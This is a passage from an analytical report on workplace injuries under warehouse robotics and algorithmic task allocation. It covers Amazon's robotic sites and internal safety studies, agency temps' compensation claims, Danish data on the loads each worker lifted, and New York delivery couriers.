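Comparing warehouses within Amazon removes some of these differences. *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024; published in ILR Review in 2025) compared injuries at more than 140 Amazon warehouses, with and without robots, from 2016 to 2020. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The study found evidence that robots prevent some injuries by taking over dangerous tasks and cause others by leaving people with faster and more repetitive work.

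Whether total injuries rise depends on what share were severe to begin with. Suppose a conventional warehouse has ten injuries a year, five of them severe. Applying the study's percentages gives roughly 12 injuries, three severe and about nine non-severe. The total would fall only if severe injuries had made up about two-thirds or more of the original ten. Someone who counts all injuries equally and someone who cares mainly about the worst ones could therefore disagree about whether the robots helped.

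Amazon's warehouses with and without robots share many policies and recording habits, so comparing them is more reliable than comparing Amazon with its rivals. But Amazon did not assign robots to warehouses at random. According to the Senate committee, the robots are in "sortable" warehouses, which handle smaller items, while larger items go to other buildings. Heavy goods would probably cause more severe injuries with or without robots, so researchers have to separate the effect of the robots from that of the goods.

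Light duty could also explain part of the pattern. If severity depends on time away from work, and robotic sites have more easy tasks to offer injured workers, some injuries there would be recorded as non-severe even though they were no less serious. This could not produce the increase in total injuries in the ten-injury example, but it could exaggerate both percentages.

Burtch and colleagues studied work pace and sales peaks, and concluded that faster work at robotic sites explains at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries. Sales peaks help test this because orders surge while the building and its machines stay the same.

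Amazon's injury logs for 2024 list 770 serious injuries in the week before Prime Day, its summer sale, and 1,032 in the week of the sale. The week of Cyber Monday, in early December, was the worst of the year, with 1,043. These numbers cover all of Amazon's US warehouses and delivery stations, robotic or not. They are counts rather than rates, so some of the increase may reflect the longer hours people work during a sale.

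Internal Amazon documents suggest that the risk of injury per hour rises during peak season. The Strategic Organizing Center cites an interim Senate report from July 2024, which found that weekly injury rates were by far the highest around Prime Day and the winter holidays. Amazon was also short of staff for Prime Day in 2021, when it filled only 71% of its hiring needs. But peak season brings new seasonal workers as well as faster work, and their inexperience could also raise the injury rate. A weekly figure for the whole company can't separate these two effects or show whether seasonal hires suffered more than their share of the extra injuries.

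Robots change what a warehouse job consists of, while task-allocation software decides who does it. George Mason University, where Greenwood teaches, claimed in the headline of its article about the study, *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), that automation has "just reshuffled the risk". The study found a reshuffling between kinds of injury, not between workers. Two warehouses could have identical robots and identical injury totals even if one rotated its pickers every two hours and the other left the same 20 people at the fastest stations all year. Full Facility Load Balancing would change who works where in buildings that already have robots, so comparing sites with and without robots is a poor guide to its effects.

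### Injuries missing from the logs

The injuries that seem to increase with robots are also the ones most likely to be missing from employers' logs. Gelman describes BLS-sponsored research on the agency's injury survey, which relies on those logs. The research found that the survey was worst at capturing conditions that are less obviously work-related, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, and claims filed long after the injury. In Washington State, researchers could match only about 70% of the compensation claims that should have been in the survey to survey records. Outside researchers' estimates of the undercount range from 20% to 70%.

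Robotic warehouses probably fail to record a larger share of injuries than conventional ones because their work is more repetitive. If so, the true rise in non-severe injuries at robotic sites would be more than 77%. If every site failed to record the same share, the comparison between the two types of warehouse would still hold.

The Senate committee accuses Amazon of adding to the undercount. Amazon runs first aid centres in many warehouses, and an injury that needs only first aid does not have to go in the log. The committee found that staff at these centres often delayed sending workers to outside doctors or treated them in-house, which kept cases out of the log. Amazon denies this, saying that workers can seek outside care whenever they like, that the committee relied on anonymous anecdotes and a citation at one warehouse, and that an OSHA investigation of its record-keeping found only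 small clerical errors.

If the committee is right, Amazon's true injury rate is higher than its published rate. The effect on the gap between Amazon and other warehouses would be hard to estimate, because those warehouses under-report injuries too.

### Amazon's internal studies

Over 18 months, majority staff of the Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. The December 2024 report is openly hostile to the company, and workers who come forward are unlikely to be representative. The report's most useful evidence comes from Amazon's own research.

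Amazon started Project Soteria in 2020 to find out why injuries had fallen to about 40% below their 2019 level early in the pandemic. The team analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees and considered 42 possible factors, including the weight people lifted, the number of items they handled and the disciplinary warnings they received.

Amazon had temporarily paused its automatic warnings for slow workers and allowed unlimited unpaid time off, and both policies seemed to have helped. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. For an average full-time employee, every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of reporting an injury.

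The team asked to keep the pause on warnings while it studied the question further, and apparently to test new time-off policies at some sites. Senior leaders refused. According to an August 2020 document, they wanted recommendations that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery. The team then calculated that pickers could handle up to 341 items an hour, up from 282, without more injuries, but only if Amazon also raised unpaid time off by more than 600%, staffed every position and greatly increased warnings. The last condition is odd, since the same document linked warnings to injuries. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan, and says the company also rejected a later proposal to slow the work down.

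Soteria's findings are less conclusive than the committee suggests. Amazon changed several policies at once in March 2020, just as the pandemic changed what customers ordered and who was willing to come to work. Injuries could also partly explain the warnings, because a worker with a sore back may slow down and get a warning before reporting the injury. Time off might reduce reports as well as injuries, since workers who have it can rest a sore shoulder at home without telling anyone. Amazon was unusually well placed to run an experiment that varied one policy at a time, which would have helped settle these questions.

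Amazon asked another internal team to review the work. That team suggested that injuries came from workers' "frailty" and "intrinsic likelihood of injury" rather than speed. Amazon says that its economists found Soteria flawed and inaccurate, and that the company never used it.

Frailty and speed can together explain an injury. The Amazon manager's comparison of two workers suggested that the same work can be safe for one person and harmful to another. If so, a warehouse that sets the same pace for everyone puts some workers at more risk than others.

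The warning system is a clearer example of software that might shift risk between workers. In roles with numerical targets, it ranked workers by items processed and automatically warned the slowest 5%. Amazon lowered this to 3% in October 2020 and later restored it to 5%. Somebody is always in the bottom 5%, however fast the group becomes, although in October 2020 a worker also had to be below half the expected rate. If warnings cause injuries, the system concentrates that risk on slow workers, including some who are slow because they are already in pain. This would be a distribution effect, but between fast and slow workers. The documents in the committee's report do not show whether seasonal hires or agency temps got more of the warnings.

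In 2021, another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated that pickers could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before their risk of a lower-back injury increased, according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, a press report republished by Sanders's office. With an hour of breaks, that is about 216 movements an hour. If each item picked counts as one movement, the 282 items an hour in Soteria's calculations is about 30% above that rate. One worker told the committee of a target of 450 items an hour.

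The team also designed a way to keep workers under the limit. The committee says Amazon rejected it after testing its effect on "customer experience". Amazon says it was testing whether forced breaks slowed the work and reduced strain injuries, and that the breaks were ineffective. Even if so, that would not show that the limit was wrong. Software that already counts every pick could instead enforce the limit by moving workers to a different job after 1,940 movements. That might not help if the new job, such as packing boxes, also strained the back.

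Amazon's main reply to the committee is that its injury rate has fallen while its deliveries have become faster, the opposite of what one would expect if speed caused injuries. It attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers. That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the argument, because shorter trips can speed up deliveries without anyone in the warehouse working faster. The trend in delivery times therefore cannot show that a faster work pace is safe.

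The reply also includes an example of software reducing physical strain. Amazon says its algorithms now direct workers to pick and stow items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this cut the cumulative force on the lower back by 5% on average and on the shoulder by 7%. These reductions are modest, and Amazon does not say how many injuries they prevented. They are also averages, so workers who handle the remaining items on the top and bottom shelves may have had no relief.

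### Federal and state safety cases

Regulators have had little success proving that Amazon's pace of work is dangerous. Washington State's Department of Labor and Industries cited the company for ergonomic hazards and called one violation wilful. A judge threw out the citations in 2024 after six weeks of testimony, ruling that the department had not proved the pace was hazardous. Amazon says that the judge heard evidence about Soteria's flaws and that the decision stood after an appeal.

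Federal OSHA settled its own ergonomic investigation a few months later. Amazon says the agency agreed to withdraw all but one of its ergonomic citations, though a settlement is not a finding that the work was safe.

The Washington ruling is a setback for the committee's argument, and the committee should have dealt with it more fully. The ruling does not prove that argument false, because the department had the burden of proof. It also has little bearing on inequality, because the legal question was whether the pace was hazardous, and a regulator can argue that without showing that one group of workers faced more of the hazard than another.

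Even successful citations would have cost Amazon little. OSHA could fine it at most just over $16,000 for each serious violation, and proposed less than $300,000 in total for more than 50 violations over two years. Amazon made a profit of $36.9 billion in 2023, and the cost of slowing down its warehouses would matter far more to it than the fines.

In October 2026, a coalition of labour and community groups asked New York's labour department to investigate Amazon, according to a Teamsters press release, *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). Union members at one New York warehouse have since won a state investigation, according to the Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. An investigator inside a warehouse could ask who works at which station, information that is not in OSHA's public files.

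### Subcontracted delivery drivers

In parcel delivery, a company's injury rate can leave out some of the people most at risk. Most drivers of Amazon-branded vans work for small companies that Amazon calls Delivery Service Partners. Other drivers use their own cars as independent contractors for Amazon Flex. The injury rates that Amazon reports for its own operations include neither group.

The main estimate for the subcontracted drivers, now several years old, comes from the Strategic Organizing Center. It found that 18.3% of them had injuries reported to OSHA in 2021, according to TechYes' *workers delivering Amazon's packages are injured at a 'shocking rate'*. That was more than twice the rate for delivery workers outside Amazon's network. Amazon's own warehouses and delivery stations recorded 7.9 injuries per 100 full-time workers that year.

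The comparison with warehouse staff mostly reflects differences in the work. Drivers face traffic, dogs, stairs and icy paths, and would probably have more injuries than warehouse staff whoever employed them. The comparison with other delivery workers is more relevant because the jobs are more similar, but it can't isolate the effect of the contract, since routes, parcel volumes, pay, training and vans may all differ. Operators blamed heavy quotas and pressure.

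A company that moves dangerous work to subcontractors can improve its own record without making anyone safer. Suppose the hypothetical warehouse from earlier, with 30 injuries over a million hours, also employs drivers who suffer 45 injuries over 500,000 hours. Its overall rate is 75 × 200,000 ÷ 1,500,000, or 10.0 injuries per 200,000 hours. If it transfers the drivers to subcontractors, its rate drops to 6.0, although the same 75 injuries still occur. An analyst with only the company's log would see a 40% improvement.

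Adding up the subcontractors' logs could in principle reveal the missing 45 injuries, but the logs are scattered among many small firms, and those with fewer than 20 employees at a site may not have to send OSHA anything. A small firm may also keep worse records, or be more afraid of losing its contract if it reports many injuries. Flex drivers and other self-employed couriers have no logs to include.

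A correction in *Failure to Deliver* suggests that these records may be unreliable. The Strategic Organizing Center had accidentally included three subcontractors' sites in its earlier figures for Amazon. Together, the sites had 248 workers and one recorded injury. At the rate estimated for 2021, they would have had about 45. Such a low number looks more like poor recording than exceptional safety, though three sites are far too few to judge the whole network, and they may have been open for only part of the year.

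Amazon also influences how its contractors' drivers work. Its 2025 safety report describes cameras in branded vans that give drivers feedback, with alerts to their employer if unsafe driving persists. It also describes training for more than 180,000 drivers and a right for anyone to skip a delivery that feels unsafe. These measures may well prevent injuries, but an outsider cannot check because the report gives no injury rate for the drivers. The right to skip deliveries is also less useful to a driver who fears losing the next shift.

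National figures do not show whether danger is moving from warehouses to drivers. Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026) reports that cases in warehousing fell 5.5% in 2025, to 72,800, while cases among couriers and messengers rose 11.4%, to 75,200. These are counts, which would rise if courier firms simply employed more people. BLS also changed its industry categories for 2025 and, as Gelman notes, warned against comparing industries across the old and new systems. In addition, the courier category includes people who sort parcels indoors as well as drivers.

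When delivery is subcontracted, drivers and warehouse staff work for different firms, which keep separate injury logs. Permanent staff, seasonal hires and agency temps in the same warehouse, however, normally share one log, and OSHA's files give only a single total for the hours they all worked. Comparing injury rates between these groups would require the hours each group worked as well as each injured person's contract type. A change in the site's total can therefore reveal an effect on the overall level of injury, but not how the risk was divided among the groups.

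## Records that follow individual workers

Researchers need a record for each worker to see how a warehouse divides risk among its staff. Suppose ten pickers lift a total of 20,000 kg in a day. They might lift 2,000 kg each, or two might lift 6,000 kg each while the other eight lift 1,000 kg each. The site's injury log could look the same either way. With a record of how much each picker lifted, researchers could distinguish the two cases after one shift, and after a few months they could see whether the same two people kept getting the heavy days. If the record included each picker's contract, they could also see whether those two were temps.

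Nobody seems to have published a list that does all of this. Some researchers have used warehouse logistics data, which show what each person handled, but only for small groups and without comparing contracts. Others have used workers' compensation claims, which record injuries across whole US states and separate agency temps from permanent staff, but don't show who was given the heavy pallets.

### Kilograms lifted in Danish warehouses

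The most detailed study of individual loads, published in 2024, followed 85 workers at ten Danish warehouses belonging to five retail chains. Such warehouses usually direct their workers by headset, and the chains keep records of what each person handles. According to the study's protocol, *Physical and psychosocial work environmental risk factors of low-back pain*, these records give the weight and quantity of each item, so the researchers didn't have to rely on workers' memories of how much they lifted, though some chains supplied only daily totals. For three weeks, the researchers also texted the workers twice a day, 12 hours apart, to ask them to rate their back pain, stress and bodily tiredness from 0 to 10.

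Daily loads ranged from nothing to almost 10,000 kg, with an average of 1,667 kg. Workers reported more back pain after heavier days:

| Lifted that day | Days recorded | Pain after work (0–10) | Difference from lightest days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 kg | 439 | 2.5 | – | – |
| 500–1,999 kg | 143 | 3.1 | 0.59 | 0.10 to 1.08 |
| 2,000–3,499 kg | 118 | 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 to 1.57 |
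| 3,500–4,999 kg | 191 | 3.5 | 0.93 | 0.28 to 1.58 |
| 5,000 kg or more | 50 | 3.8 | 1.26 | 0.48 to 2.03 |

One point is usually considered the smallest difference in pain that matters to a patient, so a difference of 1.26 points is meaningful. The next morning, the gap between the heaviest and lightest days was still 0.97 points. Stress after work was clearly higher only on days with loads of 5,000 kg or more, and tiredness had no clear relationship with load.

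The pain scores are estimates from a linear mixed model, which treats a worker's pain on a given day as a sum:

pain = effect of the day's load + effects of the worker's characteristics + effect of the work team + unexplained variation.

The researchers grouped the load into five categories, so the model does not require every extra kilogram to add the same amount of pain. The unexplained part of a worker's pain can be similar on neighbouring days, because someone whose back hurts on Tuesday will often still be sore on Wednesday. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, job title, years of employment, hours worked that day, and pain and stress before the study began. They then added smoking, body mass index, exercise and the workers' opinions of their workplace, such as whether it was fair. This changed the estimate for the heaviest days only slightly, from 1.19 to 1.26.

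The estimate of 1.26 depends heavily on comparing people who usually lift a lot with people who usually lift little, so it doesn't isolate what a heavy day does to someone's back compared with a light day. Only 22% of the variation in daily loads was between different days for the same worker, and the rest was between workers. Because there was so little day-to-day variation, the researchers decided against a model that would compare each worker only with themselves, which would have removed every fixed difference between people. They suspect that unusually strong workers worked many of the heaviest days, in which case the same load might hurt an average worker more.

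The 78% figure is the most relevant to unequal allocation because it shows that the same people tended to have the heavy days. If those days had rotated around the staff, most of the variation would have been within workers. But some of the warehouses packed groceries and others packed clothes or bread, and the sample included packers and supervisors as well as pickers. Someone who packs bread will lift less than someone who packs drinks, however the software assigns work. The published figures do not show how much of the 78% would remain among people with the same job at the same site, which is where an allocation rule would have its effect.

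### Sharing the load

The Danish researchers suggest that warehouses use these records to spread the lifting more evenly. Their own estimates imply that this could increase the total amount of pain. If one worker lifts 5,000 kg and another lifts 400 kg, the first has 1.26 extra points of pain relative to the lightest category and the second has none. If they share the work equally, each lifts 2,700 kg and has 0.98 extra points. The worst-off worker is in less pain, but the total rises from 1.26 to 1.96.

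A warehouse that evened out its loads could spread pain more evenly without reducing it overall, and might even increase it, because most of the increase in pain comes at fairly low loads, after which the estimates flatten out. The intervals are wide enough that the true relationship could be a straight line, and the flattening may be partly an illusion if strong workers did the heaviest days. Serious injuries may also follow a different curve from daily soreness. The protocol's goal was to find a maximum daily load that would reduce the risk of back pain, but the three-week results do not show an obvious one.

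*When the manager is an algorithm*, a 2025 conference abstract by Bláfoss, Andersen and colleagues, goes further than the 2024 cohort. It says the group found that instructing workers by headset "distributes lifting work unevenly", which raises the risk of back pain for those with the heaviest loads. The abstract cites no publication for this finding, which is probably based on the 2024 cohort. *Når chefen er en algoritme* ("When the boss is an algorithm"), a project description from Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment (NFA), says that loads vary widely between workers and from day to day, and that the algorithm was built to maximise productivity without regard to the working environment. The group is now developing a version that balances loads.

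The claim is plausible, because an algorithm that ignores weight would probably leave loads uneven. But the Danish study does not compare its cohort with warehouses where supervisors assign the work, or with the same warehouses before they installed headsets. A supervisor who gives the heavy pallets to whoever complains least could distribute lifting even less evenly than the software does. The evidence that lifting is uneven under these systems is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the systems cause it.

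The researchers also did not compare workers by contract, and their sample probably included few precarious workers. Participants had to work about 30 hours a week or more and understand Danish or English. Managers supplied the phone numbers of staff who were willing to take part. The average participant had been employed for 9.9 years, although a few very long careers probably raise that figure. An agency temp in the third week of an assignment had little chance of being included, because they might leave before the text messages started.

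### Compensation claims by agency temps

Temps are easier to find in compensation claims than in the US national injury survey. A claim goes through the insurance of the agency that employs the temp, while the survey has no way of marking an injured person as a temp. *A staffing perspective on barriers to and facilitators of temporary worker safety* adds that agencies and host companies are often confused about which of them should record a temp's injury.

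Washington State's records are especially useful because employers there report hours worked as well as claims. The state's insurance fund sorts work into 391 risk classes by hazard and reserves 16 for temps. In *Factors underlying observed injury rate differences between temporary workers and permanent peers*, Foley (2017) matched these 16 to the most similar classes of permanent work. Between 2011 and 2015, temps made 1.44 times as many lost-time claims per hour as permanent workers. Adjusted for the two groups' different mix of work, the ratio was 2.01 (95% interval 1.85 to 2.16).

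The gap has since narrowed. For 2016 to 2021, the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Temporary Worker Injury Claims* (2023) gives an adjusted ratio of 1.66. Rates fell for both groups, but faster for temps. The most dangerous occupations for temps were vehicle operation, construction, and machine operation and assembly.

Unlike temps overall, warehouse temps in Foley's figures had a lower claim rate than permanent workers in the same industry, with a ratio of 0.82. In agriculture the ratio was 5.25. The overall doubling is weak evidence about warehouses because it comes mostly from other kinds of work.

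Ohio's records suggest the opposite. *Comparative analyses of workers’ compensation claims of injury among temporary and permanent workers* (Al‐Tarawneh, Wurzelbacher and Bertke, 2020) covers more than 1.3 million claims from 2001 to 2013, including about 45,000 from temps. Ohio does not collect hours, so the study divides claims by payroll, which overstates the injury rate of workers with lower hourly pay. For example, a permanent worker might earn $40,000 a year and a temp $20,000. If the temp works half the hours at the same hourly pay, payroll measures their hours correctly. If the temp works full-time at half the hourly pay, each payroll dollar covers twice as many hours, and the temp's injury rate will look twice as high as it is.

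The researchers could not tell which was true, so they calculated both extremes. The table compares their results for lost-time claims with Washington's. Washington counts absences of four days or more as lost-time claims, while Ohio counts only those of eight or more.

| Temps' claim rate divided by permanent workers' rate | All industries | Storage warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2011–2015 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
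| Ohio, if temps only work fewer hours | 2.42 | 2.24 |
| Ohio, if temps only have lower hourly pay | 1.14 | 1.58 |

Ohio's true ratio lies between the figures in its two rows. A rough estimate can use pay data from Washington, where injured temps earned about 20–30% less than permanent workers in comparable jobs. If the same was true in Ohio and the whole difference was in hourly pay, Ohio's ratio for all industries would be around 1.7 to 1.9, close to Washington's.

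In storage warehouses, the difference in claims would disappear only if permanent workers earned 2.24 times as much per hour as temps. That seems unlikely, so Ohio's warehouse temps probably did have more lost-time injuries per hour. The result is less certain for wholesale businesses, where the ratio ranges from 0.80 to 1.75 depending on the wage assumption.

It is unclear why the warehouse results differ between the two states. The states may class different work as warehousing. Temps in Washington may have had lighter jobs, as at the British site that kept agency workers out of the loading area, or they may have been less likely to file a claim when injured. Across industries, agency temps make more injury claims than permanent workers, but the evidence on warehouses is mixed.

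The denominator can also mislead when it counts workers at a single point in time. Temps in Illinois filed about 1,500 claims a year between 2007 and 2012, or around one litigated claim per 100 workers, according to *Health Equity and Worker Justice in Temporary Staffing*. That worker count is a snapshot, so if four people in turn fill one post during a year, it includes only one of them. This turnover doesn't affect the danger per hour, but it means that any particular temp's chance of getting hurt that year is much lower than the rate suggests.

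### Inexperience

Temps could have a higher claim rate because employers give them the worst tasks, or simply because they are new, even if they do exactly the same tasks as everyone else. Foley cites a Canadian study that controlled for age, gender and occupation and found that people in their first month with an employer were four times as likely to have a lost-time claim as those with more than a year in the job.

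An effect of that size could account for the whole gap. Suppose that workers in their first month have four times the injury rate of everyone else, and that the first month makes up half of all temps' hours but only 5% of permanent workers' hours. If the base rate is 1, temps average 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1, or 2.5, and permanent workers average 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.15. Temps would then have 2.2 times the injury rate of permanent workers, even if both groups were assigned equally heavy work. These shares of hours are invented, but temps do tend to have less experience in the job. In Ohio, the median temp with a lost-time injury had been in the job for 55 days, compared with 695 days for the median permanent worker, though the hiring date was missing for around 40% of these claims. Neither the Ohio ratios nor the main Washington ones adjust for age or time in the job.

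Spanish researchers studied official records of 1.8 million non-fatal workplace injuries in 2000 and 2001. Temporary workers had nearly three times the injury rate of permanent workers, but nearly all of this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for sex, age, occupation and, above all, length of employment.

That adjustment is essential for testing whether temps get more dangerous tasks, but it arguably removes too much for judging whether temporary work is dangerous, because temps are new as a result of their short contracts. The Spanish result is evidence against the idea that task allocation explains most of the gap. It can't rule out a smaller effect within occupations, since two people with the same job title can work at very different stations.

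Inexperience is also partly linked to the software. According to Zanoni and colleagues, digital tools help companies staff warehouses with newcomers. These tools could raise injuries by increasing the number of workers in their first month, even without sending any of them to a more dangerous aisle.

Following temps who become permanent could separate the effect of the contract from that of experience. Agency managers told Foley that this change often happens after three to six months. If a worker's daily kilograms dropped in the week the contract changed, experience could hardly be the reason, because a worker gains little of it in a week.

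### Tasks and training

To find out what explained the claim rates, Foley interviewed 460 injured workers, 194 of them temps. He chose permanent workers who resembled the temps in industry, age, sex and time in the job, and adjusted the answers for these and other differences. The temps reported clearly lower exposure to dust, biological hazards, crowding and falls, although Foley had good reason to expect them to report more hazards. For machinery and ergonomic hazards such as lifting, there was no significant difference.

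Temps received less preparation than permanent workers. About 43% said the host company had checked whether they had experience of the work, compared with 65% of permanent workers. More than 40% had never had safety training from the host company, while about a quarter of permanent workers had never had any from their employer. Temps also had less control over their schedules, but they were no less likely to receive suitable protective equipment, and they reported closer supervision.

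So Foley's evidence favours training over dangerous tasks as the explanation, but it is weakened by interviewing only people who had been hurt. Suppose an untrained temp can get injured doing a moderately risky job, while a trained permanent worker usually gets injured only in a very risky one. Injured temps will then describe milder hazards than injured permanent workers do, even if temps as a whole face just as many. Foley also points out that the interviews recorded perceptions, and that a newcomer may not recognise a hazard. A new picker could call a 4,000 kg day normal. Logged kilograms, like those in the Danish study, would not depend on the worker's perception.

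The interviews hint at how temps might end up in more dangerous work after they arrive. Of the temps, 24% said their duties had changed since they started at the host company. Most of this group said this happened frequently and that they did not feel able to refuse, and about half said the agency did not know. Agencies have some reason to keep temps away from danger because they pay for the insurance, and all the agency managers Foley interviewed said they banned work at great heights. An agency cannot enforce such a ban if it doesn't know that the host has moved someone. However, 21% of permanent workers also reported changes of duties, and the difference between the two groups disappeared after adjustment.

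### Who files a claim

Injured workers must also decide to file a claim, and temps could be more or less inclined to do so. Some researchers suspect that temps file more false claims, because their next assignment is uncertain and the agency does not see what happened. Foley reasoned that false claims would be mostly for strains, which are harder to verify than cuts or fractures. But strains and similar conditions made up a slightly smaller share of claims among temps than among permanent workers, so there is little sign of widespread fraud.

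The same pattern fits the opposite suspicion, that temps under-report their injuries, at least as well. A sore back is easier to hide than a broken wrist, so strains would be the first injuries to drop out of the records. Host companies and agencies often told Foley that their temps hoped for permanent jobs, which would give them a reason not to report injuries. He also cites a study of low-wage workers in Los Angeles who did not report injuries because they feared for their future employment, although it did not compare temps with direct hires. Under-reporting may partly explain Washington's low figure for warehouses, where so much of the work is lifting.

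Temps who report an injury tend to fare worse financially. *Do Temporary Workers Experience Additional Employment and Earnings Risk After Workplace Injuries?* (2022) used California records and found that injured temps lost more of their earnings than injured direct hires. Compensation benefits closed only part of the gap. Two workers with the same injury can therefore lose very different amounts, and the injury rate doesn't measure that difference.

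### Software in the records

Most of these claims studies cannot show whether software affects injuries, because they have no data on how workers were assigned tasks. A claim file lists the injured person's employer, risk class, injury, lost days and costs, and sometimes the hiring date. It does not record whether a headset, a supervisor or a rota sent the person to the place where the injury happened. Much of the data is also old. The Ohio records run from 2001 to 2013, and the Spanish ones predate most of the systems now in use. Algorithms cannot have created an injury gap between temporary and permanent workers that existed before algorithmic scheduling, although they may since have widened or narrowed it.

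Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025) measured algorithmic management itself in a study of logistics workers and found that it was associated with more occupational accidents, musculoskeletal pain and psychological distress. They compared workers at a single point in time, so the software may have come before the accidents, or companies with fast and dangerous work may be more likely to install it.

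## Surveys and crash records of delivery riders

Self-employed couriers seldom appear in compensation claims or employers' injury logs, so most of what researchers know about their injuries comes from surveys. Researchers can also use surveys to find out how much couriers rely on the income, which they can't learn from claims. But the couriers who respond may not be typical, and almost every questionnaire defines an injury differently.

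### Dependence and injury in New York

The most useful survey took place in New York in June and July 2022, when the city was preparing a minimum pay rule for couriers. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *A Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers in NYC* (2022) describes how officials obtained contact details from the delivery apps, then texted and emailed nearly everyone who had delivered restaurant meals in the last quarter of 2021, about 122,500 people.

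Laskaris and colleagues analysed 1,650 couriers' answers to the safety questions. They excluded people who had stopped delivering or who delivered on foot. They counted a courier as injured if an injury at work had led to missed work, loss of consciousness or medical care, or if an assault on the job had caused any injury. They classed couriers as fully dependent if delivery was their only or main job.

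Two-thirds of the sample were fully dependent. Of these 1,104 couriers, 27.6% had suffered an injury, compared with 10.3% of the 546 who delivered as a side job. The first figure is 2.7 times the second, but the two groups also differed in other ways, such as sex and English ability. To allow for this, the researchers used a regression model that can be simplified to

log(share injured) = *a* + *b* × (1 if delivery is the main job, 0 if not) + effects of other characteristics.

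The number *e* raised to the power *b* is the prevalence ratio. It shows how many times more common injury is among dependent couriers than among side-job couriers who are alike in the other characteristics. The researchers added those characteristics in three steps:

| Characteristics in the model | Prevalence ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, ethnicity, English ability, time in the job | 2.39 | 1.83 to 3.12 |
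| The same, plus vehicle | 2.02 | 1.54 to 2.64 |
| The same, plus vehicle and weekly hours | 1.61 | 1.20 to 2.16 |

Including vehicle type lowers the ratio because dependent couriers more often rode e-bikes or mopeds (48.7%, compared with 26.2% of side-job couriers), and injury was about 2.3 times as common among riders as among car drivers. Including hours has a similar effect because about 40% of dependent couriers usually worked 40 hours a week or more, compared with 5% of side-job couriers.

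The right ratio depends on why couriers have the vehicles and hours they have. Someone who can't afford a car may ride an e-bike and also have few other ways to earn a living. The e-bike is then a separate cause of injury that happens to go with dependence, and the model should adjust for it. Another courier may buy an e-bike after deciding to deliver full-time. The e-bike is then part of how dependence leads to injury, and adjusting for it hides some of the harm. Long hours are even more likely to result from dependence, since a courier with no other income has to work until the rent is covered. The ratio of 2.39 is therefore closer to the total effect of dependence, and 1.61 is closer to what remains among couriers with the same vehicle and similar hours.

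Even the 1.61 may partly reflect extra time on the road, because the survey recorded hours in only three bands (under 20, 20 to 39, and 40 or more). A dependent courier working 18 hours and a side-job courier working six would both fall in the lowest band. The top band contained only 26 side-job couriers to compare with 439 dependent couriers.

A rough calculation suggests that longer hours could explain much of the difference. If typical hours in the three bands are 10, 30 and 45, dependent couriers averaged about 31 hours a week and side-job couriers about 18, a ratio of 1.75. Dividing the raw ratio of 2.7 by 1.75 leaves about 1.5, and the heavier use of e-bikes and mopeds would explain part of what remains. Dependent couriers are clearly more likely to get hurt, but it is less clear that their risk per hour of work is much higher.

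The link between dependence and injury also seemed to vary by vehicle. After adjustment for hours and the other characteristics, the ratio was 2.10 for car drivers (1.30 to 3.41) but 1.29 for e-bike and moped riders (0.91 to 1.83), which is compatible with no link. The two intervals overlap widely, so the difference between vehicles could be due to chance.

A lower ratio among riders would not necessarily mean that dependence adds fewer injuries, because riders have more injuries to begin with. The city found that 28.7% of e-bike and moped couriers and 10% of car couriers had suffered a serious injury. Rates of 23% for riders and 6% for drivers among side-job couriers would roughly fit those totals. With those rates, ratios of 1.29 for riders and 2.10 for drivers would both mean about seven more injured people per 100 among dependent couriers.

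Dependent couriers were also more likely than side-job couriers to report an assault (25.3% versus 11.7%), with a ratio of 1.36 after full adjustment. Couriers who took the survey in a language other than English were 1.68 times as likely to report an assault as those who took it in English, but no more likely to report an injury. Laskaris and colleagues suggest that discrimination may explain the assaults. If a dispatch rule had sent these couriers on riskier journeys, their injuries would probably have risen too, although a survey this small could miss a modest effect.

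### Who answered and when they were hurt

Only 6.5% of the couriers contacted gave usable answers to the city's survey. Couriers who had been in a crash may have been more willing to answer questions about safety, which would inflate the injury figures. If this happened equally in both groups, it would change the ratio between them much less than the figures themselves. For example, if injured couriers in both groups were twice as likely to respond as uninjured ones, the true figures would be about 16% and 5.4%, a slightly larger ratio than the one observed.

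The bias would distort the comparison more if it affected only one group. The survey was about working conditions on the apps, and dependent couriers had more at stake. If injured couriers were twice as likely to respond as uninjured ones, but only in the dependent group, the true figures would be 16% and 10.3%, and the raw ratio would drop from 2.7 to about 1.6. The survey data cannot rule this out.

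The couriers reported whether they had *ever* been hurt while delivering, but reported only their current dependence and hours. A student who broke a wrist in 2020 while delivering on Saturdays and was delivering full-time by 2022 would count as an injured dependent courier. An injury might even create dependence if it made someone lose their other job. The model adjusts for time in the job, but not for changes in hours or income during that time.

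Leaving out former couriers could also exaggerate the gap. After a bad crash, couriers with another job may find it easier to quit than those without one, so the survey would miss more of the injured side-job couriers. There could be many of them, since 39% of the phone numbers in the apps' records had deliveries in at most two weeks of the quarter. But the worst injuries would also have forced some dependent couriers to stop delivering, which would hide harm in that group.

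The city also estimated an annual injury rate by calculating each courier's total hours from their start date and usual week. E-bike and moped couriers had an estimated rate of about 32 injuries with time off work per 100 full-time workers a year. The rate for such injuries in Amazon's warehouses was about 1.0 in 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because workers report 50–100% more injuries than employers record, according to research cited by the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Even half the couriers' rate would still be many times the Amazon rate.

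### Deaths among New York couriers

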